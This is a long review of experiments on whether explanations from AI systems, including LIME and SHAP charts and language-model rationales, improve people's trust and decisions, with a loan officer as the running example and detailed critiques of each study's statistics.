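Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, following it more often can't improve accuracy by itself. So if the differences in the table are real, every kind of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap like the one between 54.2% and 46.9% could easily arise by chance. The results are a good reason to test two-sided arguments in a larger study, but they don't establish that such arguments work best.

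People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases and the reasoning trace in only 56.5%, although only the trace came from the model's own work on the problem. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. Yet their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful, at 55.8% compared with 66.7%. Some people may have called a trace unhelpful because they already doubted the answer. Still, a company that chose explanations by asking users what helped them would probably have picked the one-sided argument.

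### More reliance without better decisions

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations were. GPT-4o predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income, and justified its predictions in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. Each of the 320 participants made 20 decisions and saw after each one whether it was right. A quarter of the participants saw the predictions without explanations.

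The researchers expected persuasive text to make people less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, though only the increase for neutral text was clearly significant. Extremely persuasive text had a smaller effect on reliance, perhaps because people found its exaggeration unconvincing. It also slowed them down.

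GPT-4o was right on roughly 70% of the cases. If an explanation raised acceptance of right and wrong predictions equally by, say, five points, the formula gives a gain in accuracy of

0.05 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 0.02

or two points, which an experiment with 80 people per group could easily miss. The lack of improvement is therefore roughly what one would expect if the explanations simply made people more compliant. Marusich and colleagues also report that reliance rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones, so people seemed to become less discerning. That would be a more serious problem, but it comes from an analysis that they had not planned in advance.

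Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, measured changes of mind directly. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. About half also saw a SHAP chart. The model had been 98% accurate in testing, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 0.995 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the AI's advice made their decisions somewhat less accurate overall.

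Matschak and colleagues present the study as evidence that explanations can make decisions worse, but the direct comparison between the groups doesn't establish this. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.105) and helpful ones (0.039). Over the 12 cars, this amounts to about 0.3 extra harmful switches and 0.1 extra helpful ones per person. With 200 people, neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

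The argument that explanations did harm relies on a statistical model of what happened between seeing an explanation and switching. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. Among people with similar beliefs about competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches, so transparency seems to have had some of the intended benefit. Overall, perceived transparency was associated almost equally with harmful switches (0.173) and helpful ones (0.174), which again resembles explanation A.

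This account of how explanations could backfire is plausible, and responsibility deserves more attention than it usually gets. A loan officer who feels the model made the decision has less reason to check it. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They asked about transparency, trust and responsibility after the last car, so some participants may have reported trusting the AI because they had already followed it.

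### Recommendations with and without a rationale

The experiment closest to a loan officer's job took place at MIT Solve, which runs challenges for projects with a social purpose. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) recruited 228 evaluators, who made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

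*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), which quotes a newer paper on the experiment, reports that the AI's recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with rationales, even though the rationales made evaluators more compliant. The rationales had the most effect when the AI recommended rejection, and they led evaluators to reject many more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Lane and colleagues think people read the rationale instead of checking the proposal.

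This pattern would be particularly bad for a bank, which never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If an explanation mainly made officers more willing to refuse applicants, it would cause mistakes that no one at the bank could see.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company article about the research, adds that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, compared with 54% for evaluators working alone. If these figures are right, the rationales barely changed how often people followed the AI and must instead have changed which recommendations they followed. A study that measured only overall reliance would have missed the damage.

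The result still needs some caution because the expert panel was giving its opinion of early ideas, and no one yet knows which of them would have succeeded. An earlier abstract by Lane and colleagues, apparently about the same experiment, also gives a more favourable picture. In its mouse-tracking data, evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's rejections on objective criteria overrode the AI more often, especially when they had a rationale to read. One guess that would fit both accounts is that rationales make careful readers more critical but give hurried ones an excuse to stop checking.

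In another experiment, people who read explanations checked the evidence less but judged the claims just as well. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to fact-check eight claims with an AI that was right about half of them. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Some read an explanation of the verdict, some read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and others saw only the verdict and how certain the AI was. Everyone could open two documents with evidence about each claim.

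Participants used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. Yet 83% of those without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. The explanations seem to have replaced some checking, as in the MIT Solve study, without making people worse at spotting wrong verdicts. Having the evidence one click away may have protected them, but the experiment can't confirm that because every group had it.

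### Whether measures of trust agree

Many studies of explanations only ask people how much they trust the AI, which is reasonable only if stated trust closely matches behaviour. Warren and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between people's stated trust in the fact-checking AI and how often they used its verdicts. Differences in stated trust therefore account for about 18% of the variation in reliance (0.425 squared).

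Even this figure may be too high. The paper reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups, between −0.17 and −0.35. The overall correlation could still be positive, but only if the groups differed greatly from one another. They did not differ significantly in trust or reliance, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. Reversing the signs wouldn't fully solve the problem, because correlations of 0.17 to 0.35 in similar groups should not combine to give an overall correlation of 0.425.

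In the car-price experiment, trust in the AI's competence correlated at 0.174 with helpful switches and 0.263 with harmful ones. People who said they trusted the AI followed it somewhat more, but there is no sign that they were better at judging when to follow it. A bank could therefore use stated trust as a rough guide to how much people rely on the AI, but would learn very little from it about whether they rely on it when it is right.

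These correlations compare one person with another, so they can't show whether a change to the system that raises stated trust will also raise reliance. It may not, since stated trust and reliance diverged somewhat in Wang and colleagues' experiment and in the Eurovision study.

Measures of behaviour can also give different results. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, and switching, the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Suppose an officer already agrees with the model on 70 files out of 100 and switches on 15 of the other 30. Agreement is 85% and switching is 50%. If seeing confidence scores leads the officer to switch on three more files, switching rises by ten points, but agreement rises by only three. When the study compared confidence scores, explanations and predictions alone, the groups differed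 significantly in switching but not in agreement. Researchers who measured only agreement could have concluded that confidence scores had no effect on trust.

Neither measure separates right advice from wrong advice, but researchers can do so by reporting how often people accept each, as Palod and colleagues do. With those two rates and the AI's accuracy, researchers can calculate how often people's final decisions would be right in a task with two possible answers, and how that would change with a better or worse model.

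### What the applicant needs

Calibration matters to the loan officer, who can accept or overrule the model, but the applicant can do neither. People who defend explanations for reasons other than calibration can argue that someone refused a loan deserves to know why, even if the refusal was correct and the explanation doesn't make the bank's decisions more accurate. Knowing why may help the applicant plan and make the refusal feel less arbitrary.

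The law recognises both purposes. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight and gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that uses the system. An explanation that does not help officers catch more errors fails to improve oversight, but it could still serve the individual's right to an explanation.

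Supporters of calibrated trust can answer that an applicant's acceptance of a decision is not always good either. In the Irish researchers' court study, explanations made people less inclined to appeal. Suppose the bank refuses 100 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group appeals. If every justified appeal succeeds, the bank corrects ten mistakes. If an explanation reduced appeals to a quarter of each group, the bank would correct only five, though all the applicants might feel more fairly treated. If the explanation discouraged only the 80 applicants the bank rightly refused, it would save everyone some trouble and the bank would still correct ten mistakes.

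Whether the bank should want applicants to accept a refusal depends partly on whether the refusal is right. But fairness still matters. If two explanations lead to the same number of corrected mistakes, the bank should prefer the one applicants find more respectful.

The two purposes may also call for different explanations. Arguments for and against a refusal might help an officer catch a mistake, even if another language model wrote them without knowing how the bank's model had reached its decision. The applicant needs to know what actually caused the refusal, because a plausible but unfaithful reason could lead them to spend a year paying off debt that hadn't affected the decision.

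## An experiment that varied both fidelity and robustness

Few experiments vary how faithful an explanation is. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) found only two among 21 studies of trust in AI. *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust* varied both fidelity and robustness with the same participants and the same measures of trust. This design seems to test the dispute between the four views directly, but the study is small, and its behavioural measure of trust probably didn't measure trust.

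### The tasks

Wang and colleagues recruited 30 people through their own social networks. All had a university degree, and most were between 25 and 34. The reported age groups add up to 31, perhaps because two groups overlap at 34 and the researchers counted someone twice. This slip doesn't affect the results.

The task was to predict school grades. The data came from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Student Performance* (2014), which covers 649 students of Portuguese at two secondary schools in Portugal. The researchers kept ten facts about each student, such as study time, absences, past class failures and internet access at home, and trained a model to sort the students into six grades from A+ to F.

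In each task, participants saw one student's details and grade, usually with a chart of how much each fact had mattered. They then predicted the grade of a new student. Each round had eight tasks:

- Three used LIME, with a high-fidelity chart, a low-fidelity chart or no chart.
- Three did the same with SHAP.
- Two tested robustness with LIME. The student's details changed slightly twice, and the chart changed either a little or a lot each time.

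Each participant completed two rounds, or 16 tasks, in random order. After each task, they rated five statements about the system from 1 to 5, and the average rating was the measure of self-reported trust. The behavioural measure was the share of their decisions that were "appropriate".

| Comparison | Self-reported trust | Share of appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| High fidelity or no chart | No significant difference | Higher with the chart (LIME p = .048, SHAP p = .003) |
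| Low fidelity or no chart | No significant difference | Higher with the chart (LIME p = .048, SHAP p < .001) |
| High or low fidelity | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| LIME or SHAP at the same fidelity | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Stable or unstable LIME charts | No significant difference | Higher with stable charts (t = 3.842, p < .001) |

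The researchers predicted that only high-fidelity charts would raise trust, but they rejected that hypothesis. They conclude that people have more trust when given an explanation of either fidelity than when given none, and that greater robustness leads to greater trust, at least as shown in behaviour.

### What the behavioural measure recorded

The paper doesn't define "appropriate decision". The term could mean a decision that matched the student's real grade or one that matched the model's prediction. Either way, the measure is closer to accuracy than to trust.

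Suppose a low-fidelity chart gives most weight to internet access, and the new student has internet at home but has failed three classes. A participant who trusts the chart predicts a B. Another ignores it, considers the failed classes and predicts an F. If F is the right answer, the second participant scores as more trusting on this measure.

Participants also had no obvious way to show reliance, since the paper doesn't mention any model prediction for the new student that they could have accepted or rejected. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), on which this study builds, measured reliance by counting how often people changed a correct answer to match the system's wrong one, a change that accuracy can't explain.

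The confusion between these measures is common enough that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments to separate them. Sixteen of the 22 reported the accuracy of final decisions, which alone doesn't show whether people relied on the AI when they should have. Twenty had people answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Wang and colleagues' participants answered only once, so we can't tell whether a chart changed anyone's mind.

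The behavioural results make more sense as results about accuracy. People predicted grades better after seeing a chart than after seeing none, and better after seeing stable charts than unstable ones. The second finding fits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's argument about prediction, since someone who has just seen three charts with different accounts of what matters has little basis for a prediction, however much they trust the system.

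It is harder to see why high-fidelity charts didn't help more than low-fidelity ones; one possible reason is that the model was poor. Wang and colleagues don't report its accuracy, but they left out the students' two earlier grades, which are by far the best predictors of the final grade. Cortez and Silva's *Using Data Mining to Predict Secondary School Student Performance* used the same data but divided the final grades into five levels instead of six. Its best method was right 76.1% of the time with the earlier grades and only 36.7% without them. Always guessing the most common level would have been right 31.0% of the time.

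If the new model was about as weak, and decisions counted as appropriate when they matched the real grade, fidelity could hardly have made a difference. A participant who learned from the charts to copy the model perfectly would still have been wrong on most students. If decisions counted as appropriate when they matched the model, faithful charts should have helped. The lack of a difference would then suggest that participants paid little attention to the weights, or that the two kinds of chart differed less than the researchers intended.

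### Whether the charts differed as intended

The researchers used permutation importance to decide which charts were faithful. This method shuffles the values of one fact, such as number of absences, at random among the students. The more the model's performance then falls, the more important the fact is. The researchers made LIME and SHAP charts, adjusted the high-fidelity ones by hand to match the ranking of facts by importance, and altered the low-fidelity ones to depart from it.

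Permutation importance describes the model's behaviour over all students, while LIME and SHAP explain its prediction for a single student. Suppose past failures are the most important fact overall. For a student who has never failed a class but has missed 60 lessons, the model may predict a low grade mainly because of the absences. A faithful chart would put absences first, and moving failures to the top would make it less faithful. Some of the "high-fidelity" charts may therefore have been misleading. The researchers could have checked this by computation, as Papenmeier and colleagues did, but report no such check.

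The comparison of LIME with SHAP also shows little, because after the adjustments both charts match the same ranking and differ mainly in how they look.

The paper also states that participants based their predictions on both the ranking and the charts, so they could apparently see the ranking and could have noticed that a low-fidelity chart contradicted it. A loan officer has no such ranking to compare with the reasons on the screen. If participants did compare the charts with the ranking, the lack of a difference between high and low fidelity would be a serious problem for the view that better explanations earn more trust. But they may not have had time, since the researchers expected the whole study to take 15 to 25 minutes, which leaves about a minute and a half at most for each task and its five ratings.

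The robustness tasks have a related problem. The stable charts started from high-fidelity ones and changed only slightly, while the weights in the unstable charts fluctuated considerably. A single ranking defined fidelity, and such different charts could not all have matched it, so the unstable charts were also less faithful at least some of the time. Low fidelity did no measurable harm in the other tasks, which suggests that the instability mattered here, but the study can't separate the effects of instability and low fidelity.

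### How much the statistics can show

For the LIME charts, the main statistical test gave F(2, 87) = 3.839, p = .025. F compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them. The 87 means the researchers analysed 90 scores, one from each of 30 people in each of three conditions, as if they came from 90 different people. Treating the scores as repeated measurements of the same 30 people would have given F(2, 58).

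*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) includes this error because it often makes weak evidence look significant. Here it may have had the opposite effect. According to *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, which uses experiments on mice as its example, the risk of false positives can rise when each animal receives the same treatment several times and the analysis ignores this. Wang and colleagues' participants did each kind of task twice, but the figure of 87 implies that the researchers had already combined the two results into one score. The remaining problem is mostly a loss of sensitivity, because some people are better at predicting grades than others and the analysis treats those differences as noise.

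This matters most for the comparison of high and low fidelity. The two LIME charts have the same p-value against no chart, so their average scores must have been almost identical. Let d be their lead over no chart in standard deviations. With 30 scores in each condition, F works out as 10d², so

d = √(3.839 / 10) ≈ 0.62

That lead was barely significant, so a difference between high and low fidelity would have had to be about as large to reach significance. In the egg-cooker study, adding an explanation raised trust by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and this experiment would probably not have detected a fidelity effect of that size. For SHAP (F = 10.500), the low-fidelity charts had a smaller p-value against no chart than the high-fidelity charts did, so people must have done slightly better with the low-fidelity charts. That difference was not significant, but it is the opposite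 of what we would expect if higher fidelity increased trust.

The researchers ran about a dozen main tests. A simple correction for multiple tests would divide the usual threshold of .05 by 12, giving roughly .004. The SHAP and robustness results would meet that threshold, but the LIME result would not.

The robustness result looks like the strongest positive result, since the researchers compared each participant's two scores directly. The average advantage of stable charts was 3.842 / √30 ≈ 0.70 standard deviations of the individual differences. However, only two of the eight tasks in each round tested robustness, so each participant judged stable charts twice and unstable charts twice. Each task involved a particular student, and the paper doesn't mention rotating the students between conditions. If the students in the unstable tasks were harder to predict, participants would have done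 worse on those tasks regardless of the charts. Using more students, rather than more participants, would fix this.

A different problem with the ratings is that participants were probably giving their general opinion of a system they had seen in several forms. One of the five statements they rated, even after tasks with no chart, was that the system "can explain well the reasons behind students' performance". People who had just seen no explanation would surely agree less with that statement if they were judging that task alone, yet average ratings did not differ significantly between having a chart and having none. The ratings also combine trust in the system's results with trust in its explanations, so a fall in one could go unnoticed if the other stayed the same.

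Wang and colleagues emphasise that the two measures gave contrasting results, but they never tested the difference between those results directly, which is another mistake on Makin and Orban de Xivry's list. There might have been a smaller effect on the ratings, in the same direction, that a sample of 30 people was too small to detect. The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had about 309 participants on average.

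### Why it cannot show a combined effect

The experiment tested fidelity and robustness in separate tasks. The fidelity tasks showed one chart at a time, and both robustness tasks started from a faithful chart, so no one saw a chart that was unfaithful but stable, the combination that most worries critics of using stability to test explanations.

Researchers would have to vary the stability of both faithful and unfaithful charts to find out whether fidelity and stability interact. Suppose stability raised people's scores by 20 points with faithful charts. If it did the same with unfaithful charts, the two effects would add up. If it instead lowered scores with unfaithful charts by 10 points, perhaps because people were more willing to follow a chart that kept making the same mistake, the value of stability would depend on fidelity. The study is compatible with either result.

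The experiment also varied robustness only in the explanations. The researchers changed the weights in the charts but did not try to change the model's grades, so the study does not show how a loan officer would react if "decline" became "approve".

### What each view can claim from it

Both kinds of chart improved the behavioural score, which is consistent with the view that better explanations earn more trust. But on that view, faithful charts should also have done better than unfaithful ones, and they did not. This could be because the high-fidelity charts may not have been faithful to individual predictions, and because people saw each kind only twice, which gave them little chance to learn which ones to trust. These limitations could explain the result, but they are not evidence for the view.

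People did as well with the low-fidelity charts as with the high-fidelity ones, and better with either than with none. These results seem to fit best with the view that any convincing explanation earns trust, but the researchers didn't ask how convincing the charts were. The study also doesn't directly support the claim that merely having an explanation earns trust, because self-reported trust, the only measure clearly about trust, didn't rise significantly when people saw a chart.

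This experiment comes closer to the situation the stability view describes than those on repeated answers and contradictory explanations, because participants watched the charts change after small edits to the same student's data. They made worse predictions when the charts were unstable, but their stated trust did not fall significantly. They probably had a chance to notice the instability, since the charts appeared one after another. They may not have minded it, or the ratings may have been too insensitive to detect a loss of trust. The result supports the claim that unstable explanations are less useful, but not yet the claim that people trust them less.

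Supporters of calibrated trust care about good decisions, so the study may be more useful to them than its authors intended. If the behavioural score actually measures accuracy, stable charts seem to have improved decisions without detectably raising stated trust, and a developer who relied on the questionnaire would have missed the benefit. But the study doesn't show how often people accepted the model's right and wrong predictions, so we can't tell whether their trust became better calibrated.

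Wang and colleagues don't appear to have published a replication or a follow-up. In their conclusion, they proposed improving the charts and developing a single measure that combines people's opinions with objective properties of the explanation. Combining the measures would make results like these harder to interpret, since the main difficulty is already that one of the current measures mixes trust with accuracy.

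## How explanation quality combines with accuracy and robustness

A loan officer might correct a typo in the employer's name on an application and see the AI's grade rise from 58 to 61, changing "decline" to "approve". A good explanation might reassure the officer by showing that the applicant was already close to the cut-off, or alarm the officer by showing that the grade depended on the spelling. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't show which reaction is more likely, because it tested fidelity and robustness in separate tasks.

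### Four ways they could combine

A two-by-two experiment could answer the question. Half of the officers would use a stable model and half an unstable one, and within each half, some would see good explanations and others poor ones. There are at least four possible results:

- **The effects add up.** A good explanation raises trust by the same amount whether or not the model is stable.
- **Good explanations make up for instability.** They raise trust most when the model is unstable, because that is when officers need reassurance.
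- **Explanations matter only above some level of reliability.** Officers who have given up on a model don't care about its reasons.
- **Good explanations expose instability.** They raise trust in a stable model but lower it in an unstable one.

The table gives invented trust scores out of 100 for each possibility.

| | Unstable, poor explanation | Unstable, good explanation | Stable, poor explanation | Stable, good explanation | Difference of differences |
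|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Make up for instability | 40 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 5 − 15 = −10 |
| Matter only above some level | 40 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Expose instability | 40 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 10 − (−10) = 20 |

The last column shows the benefit of a good explanation when the model is stable minus its benefit when the model is unstable. Statisticians call this difference of differences an interaction. If it is positive, researchers still have to check whether good explanations lowered trust in the unstable model or just failed to raise it.

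Two problems could make the result misleading. If both models are reliable enough for officers to care about their reasons, the effects of explanation quality and stability may seem additive even though a threshold exists. If officers already rate the stable model near the top of the scale, a good explanation has little room to raise trust further, so explanations would seem to compensate for instability.

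### The nearest thing to a direct test

We have not yet found an experiment that crosses explanation quality with robustness to changed inputs, although one may exist. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) measured trust in explanations of predictions based on uncertain inputs, but it compared ways of presenting the uncertainty.

In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020) studied heatmaps that show which parts of a picture mattered to an image classifier. Blurring a picture can distort the heatmap even when the classifier still names the right object. In one blurred photograph, the heatmap for "fish" highlighted a man instead of the fish. The researchers trained a classifier to produce heatmaps for blurred pictures that resembled those for sharp ones. They then asked 155 people to judge what pictures showed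 at three levels of blur, with heatmaps that were distorted, corrected or taken from the sharp original.

People were right 99% of the time without blur and about 80% of the time with strong blur, regardless of the map. The map seemed to matter only with weak blur, where people made errors in 18.2% of cases with distorted maps and 9.5% with corrected ones. This is what one would expect if explanations help only when people need help and can still use it. But the difference is only about 1.9 standard errors, so it would narrowly miss significance in a simple comparison.

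Under strong blur, people also rated the corrected maps as more helpful than the distorted ones (0.60 compared with −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3), although the maps had not helped them. Participants were not asked about trust, and none of them saw a decision change. The blur obscured the picture for both the participants and the classifier, so participants became less able to check the answer as the explanation got worse.

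### Why accuracy is not robustness

The next best evidence comes from experiments that vary both explanations and accuracy. But accuracy and robustness are different. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 applications right, and clerks then re-enter the applications with trivial differences. The first model makes the same decisions again. The second changes 20 of them, so ten right decisions become wrong and ten wrong ones become right. Both models are still 80% accurate, but only the first is robust.

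Papenmeier and colleagues happened to build two classifiers that show the reverse. The first labelled tweets as offensive or inoffensive with 97% accuracy. They trained the second in the same way but with the labels reversed, so it always gave the opposite answer and was right only 3% of the time. Any typo that changes one classifier's label also changes the other's, so the two are equally robust. Yet people rated the second as much less predictable, averaging 1.8 to 2.1 compared with 2.9 to 3.2 for the first, apparently because they mistook its consistent errors for erratic behaviour.

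People also discover inaccuracy and instability in different ways. An officer can recognise an inaccurate decision from experience or from what happens later, but has to compare two versions of an application to discover an unstable one. An explanation could therefore affect how people react to errors without affecting how they react to instability.

### Faithful and random highlights at three levels of accuracy

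Papenmeier and colleagues also used a third classifier, which was right 76% of the time. Their 286 participants labelled 15 tweets, then labelled them again while seeing one classifier's answers. Some saw the four words that had most influenced the classifier highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights. The table shows average stated trust and, as a measure of behaviour, how often participants switched to the classifier's answer when their own first label was right and the classifier's was wrong.

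| Classifier's accuracy | Trust, faithful highlights | Trust, random highlights | Trust, no highlights | Switched to wrong answer, faithful | Switched to wrong answer, random | Switched to wrong answer, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 36% | 17% | 6% |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7% | 7% | 9% |

Fidelity affected stated trust only for the middle classifier, where trust was 0.4 points higher with faithful highlights than with random ones. The researchers compared conditions in pairs and did not test whether the effect of fidelity differed between classifiers. With about 32 people per condition, the effect for the middle classifier was about 2.4 standard errors larger than for the best one and about 3.1 larger than for the worst. The difference is probably real, though the published averages have only one decimal place and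 the researchers had not predicted this pattern.

The result doesn't fit any one of the four possibilities. Comparing the worst and middle classifiers suggests that explanations matter only above some level of reliability. Faithful highlights also seem to make up for the middle classifier's lower accuracy, since the best classifier leads it in trust by 0.5 points with random highlights but only 0.1 with faithful ones. But users trusted the middle classifier no more with faithful highlights than with none, while random highlights reduced their trust.

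The comparison with no highlights is even more misleading. Without highlights, users trust the best classifier 0.4 points more than the middle one. Faithful highlights reduce that gap to 0.1, entirely by lowering trust in the best classifier. A negative difference of differences can therefore appear even when explanations don't change trust in the weaker system.

The middle classifier was also a different kind of model from the other two. It gave each word a fixed weight of 1 or −1, and the researchers used those weights to choose its faithful highlights. These highlights may have included more obviously offensive words than the other two classifiers' faithful highlights did, which would make them more plausible as well as faithful. The best and worst classifiers shared a design and a highlighting method, so comparing them is fairer. Between those two, accuracy changed stated trust by 0.7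 to 1.0 points, while fidelity barely changed it for either classifier. This is consistent with accuracy and fidelity having additive effects on trust, with fidelity's effect close to zero.

The random highlights were still somewhat informative. When the researchers gave the classifiers only the four random words from a tweet, the classifiers produced their original label 72 to 77% of the time, compared with 97 to 100% for the faithful words. A less informative explanation might have done more damage.

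Highlights lowered people's stated trust in the best classifier, but people who saw faithful highlights followed it 36% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 17% for people who saw random highlights and 6% for people who saw none. This classifier made about one mistake per participant, so these percentages represent at most about eleven, five and two people. The difference between faithful highlights and none was statistically significant, but the difference between faithful and random ones could well be chance. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and want other researchers to validate the measure.

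### Matched and mismatched explanations

In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) asked 167 people to predict grades from the same Portuguese school data that Wang and colleagues used. Participants first practised on 30 students, learning the real grade and the AI's prediction each time. For the next 30, they made a prediction, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured trust by how much participants changed their predictions.

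Some participants used a good AI, with a typical error of 2.9 grade points, and others used a poor one, with a typical error of 4.1. Some saw a LIME chart explaining their AI's prediction, some saw a mismatched chart explaining the other AI's prediction, and the rest saw no chart.

| | How far people moved | Error in their final predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI | Further with no chart than with a matched one; no other significant differences | Lower with a matched chart than with a mismatched one or none |
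| Poor AI | Less far with a mismatched chart than with a matched one or none | Lower with a matched chart than with a mismatched one; no significant difference from none |

Explanation quality affected how far people moved only when the AI was poor. We would expect the opposite if explanations mattered only above some level of reliability. But the result agrees with the one for Papenmeier's middle classifier in that a bad explanation somewhat reduced trust in a fallible system, and a good one produced no more trust than no explanation did.

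With the good AI, people who had matched charts moved less than people who had no chart, but their final predictions were more accurate. The charts may therefore have helped them decide when to move, which is relevant to calibrated trust. According to the paper's discussion section, any explanation made people move further. The reported results contradict this, since people with the good AI moved furthest when they had no chart.

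The statistical tests make these results look more certain than they are. For each student, Shafti and colleagues averaged the predictions of everyone in a condition, then compared those averages across students. This shows whether a result would hold for other students, but not whether it would hold for other participants. Each combination of AI and chart had only about 28 participants. If a few stubborn participants happened to get the poor AI with mismatched charts, they would have lowered the average for every student, and the test would have counted this as 30 separate pieces of evidence. The p-value for that comparison was below .0001, but repeating the study with new participants could easily give a different result.

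The measure also depends on how far people's first predictions were from the AI's. Someone who starts one point away can't move far towards the AI, however much they trust it. Weight of advice corrects for this by dividing the movement by that distance, but the researchers used the raw movement. This mainly affects the comparison of the good AI with the poor one, because the two AIs made different predictions.

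### Explanations that protect wrong answers

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) predicted that explanations would expose errors. They showed 218 people the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, with an algorithm's score for each applicant's suitability. Three scores were accurate, and the other three were 40 percentage points too low, so an applicant who deserved 60% got 20%.

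Half of the participants also saw a chart of how five qualifications had affected each score. For the inaccurate scores, the charts contradicted the CVs. For example, one chart showed an applicant's final grade greatly lowering their score, although the grade on the CV was above average. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV should have noticed that something was wrong.

Participants noticed the inaccurate scores to some extent. Their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by an average of 26.9 points when it was inaccurate and 14.7 when it was accurate. They also reported less trust in the inaccurate algorithm (2.53 out of 5, compared with 2.97 for the accurate one). But people who saw a chart stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. Charts made no significant difference to how closely people followed the accurate scores.

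In this experiment, explanations made up for inaccuracy by making people less likely to reject wrong answers. That is a problem for a bank that wants its officers to catch mistakes. Sunny interprets the similar result in his loan game more favourably, suggesting that people tolerate errors better when a process seems open, but his study was too small to settle the matter.

The result for charts was exploratory. The paper reports p < .001 for the interaction, but the F value of 7.40 corresponds to a p of about .007. The same three applicants also seem to have had the inaccurate scores for every participant, so something about those applicants could have contributed to the difference. The study compared having a chart with not having one, so it doesn't show whether better charts would have exposed the errors.

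In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the contradictions that seemed to discourage people from accepting wrong answers were within a single text, whereas Hunsicker's participants had to compare a chart with a CV. If that explains the different results, explanations may expose a problem only when people can see it without looking elsewhere, and people can rarely see instability that way.

### Surprise as a possible mechanism

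Hunsicker and colleagues also investigated why inaccurate scores lowered trust. After each applicant, they asked whether the algorithm had returned a value that the participant expected. Inaccurate scores raised this measure of surprise by 0.62 points on a five-point scale, and each extra point of surprise went with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplying the two gives

0.62 × 0.72 ≈ 0.45

which is practically the whole difference in trust between accurate and inaccurate scores (0.44). Surprise accounted for less than half of the difference in behaviour, or 5.3 of the 12.3 points by which people deviated further from the inaccurate scores.

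The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than it appears from the arithmetic. The researchers asked about surprise and trust at the same time, so people may have called a score unexpected because they distrusted it. The researchers had also planned to test a different mechanism, the algorithm's perceived competence, and changed the plan while writing the paper.

If surprise is the mechanism, though, it could connect accuracy with robustness. An officer who corrects a typo expects the grade to stay the same, so a new grade is a surprise whether or not it is right. Even with the same model, a good explanation could then reduce or increase the surprise, depending on its content. If the officer had already read that the applicant was two points below the cut-off, the change to "approve" would be less surprising, and the explanation would make up for the instability. If the explanation had given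 high debt as the reason, and the debt hadn't changed, the new decision would be more surprising than with no explanation. No one has tested this yet.

### A survey of perceived reliability and explanation quality

Bilal, Öörni and Mezei (2026), in *Understanding Trust in GenAI*, studied reliability and explanation quality together using a survey instead of an experiment. They showed 262 people, mostly students in Finland, Sweden and the UK, an academic question with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Participants then rated how reliable the AI was and how clearly it explained its reasoning, on one item each, and answered several questions about trust.

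Ratings of reliability correlated with trust at 0.51, and ratings of explanation quality at 0.36. The researchers tested each separately as a predictor of trust. Their regression with both ratings predicted people's intention to use AI, not their trust in it. But the published correlations are enough to work out the combined result for trust. Since the two ratings also correlated with each other at 0.51, their standardised weights are

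reliability: (0.510 − 0.364 × 0.511) / (1 − 0.511²) ≈ 0.44
explanation quality: (0.364 − 0.510 × 0.511) / (1 − 0.511²) ≈ 0.14

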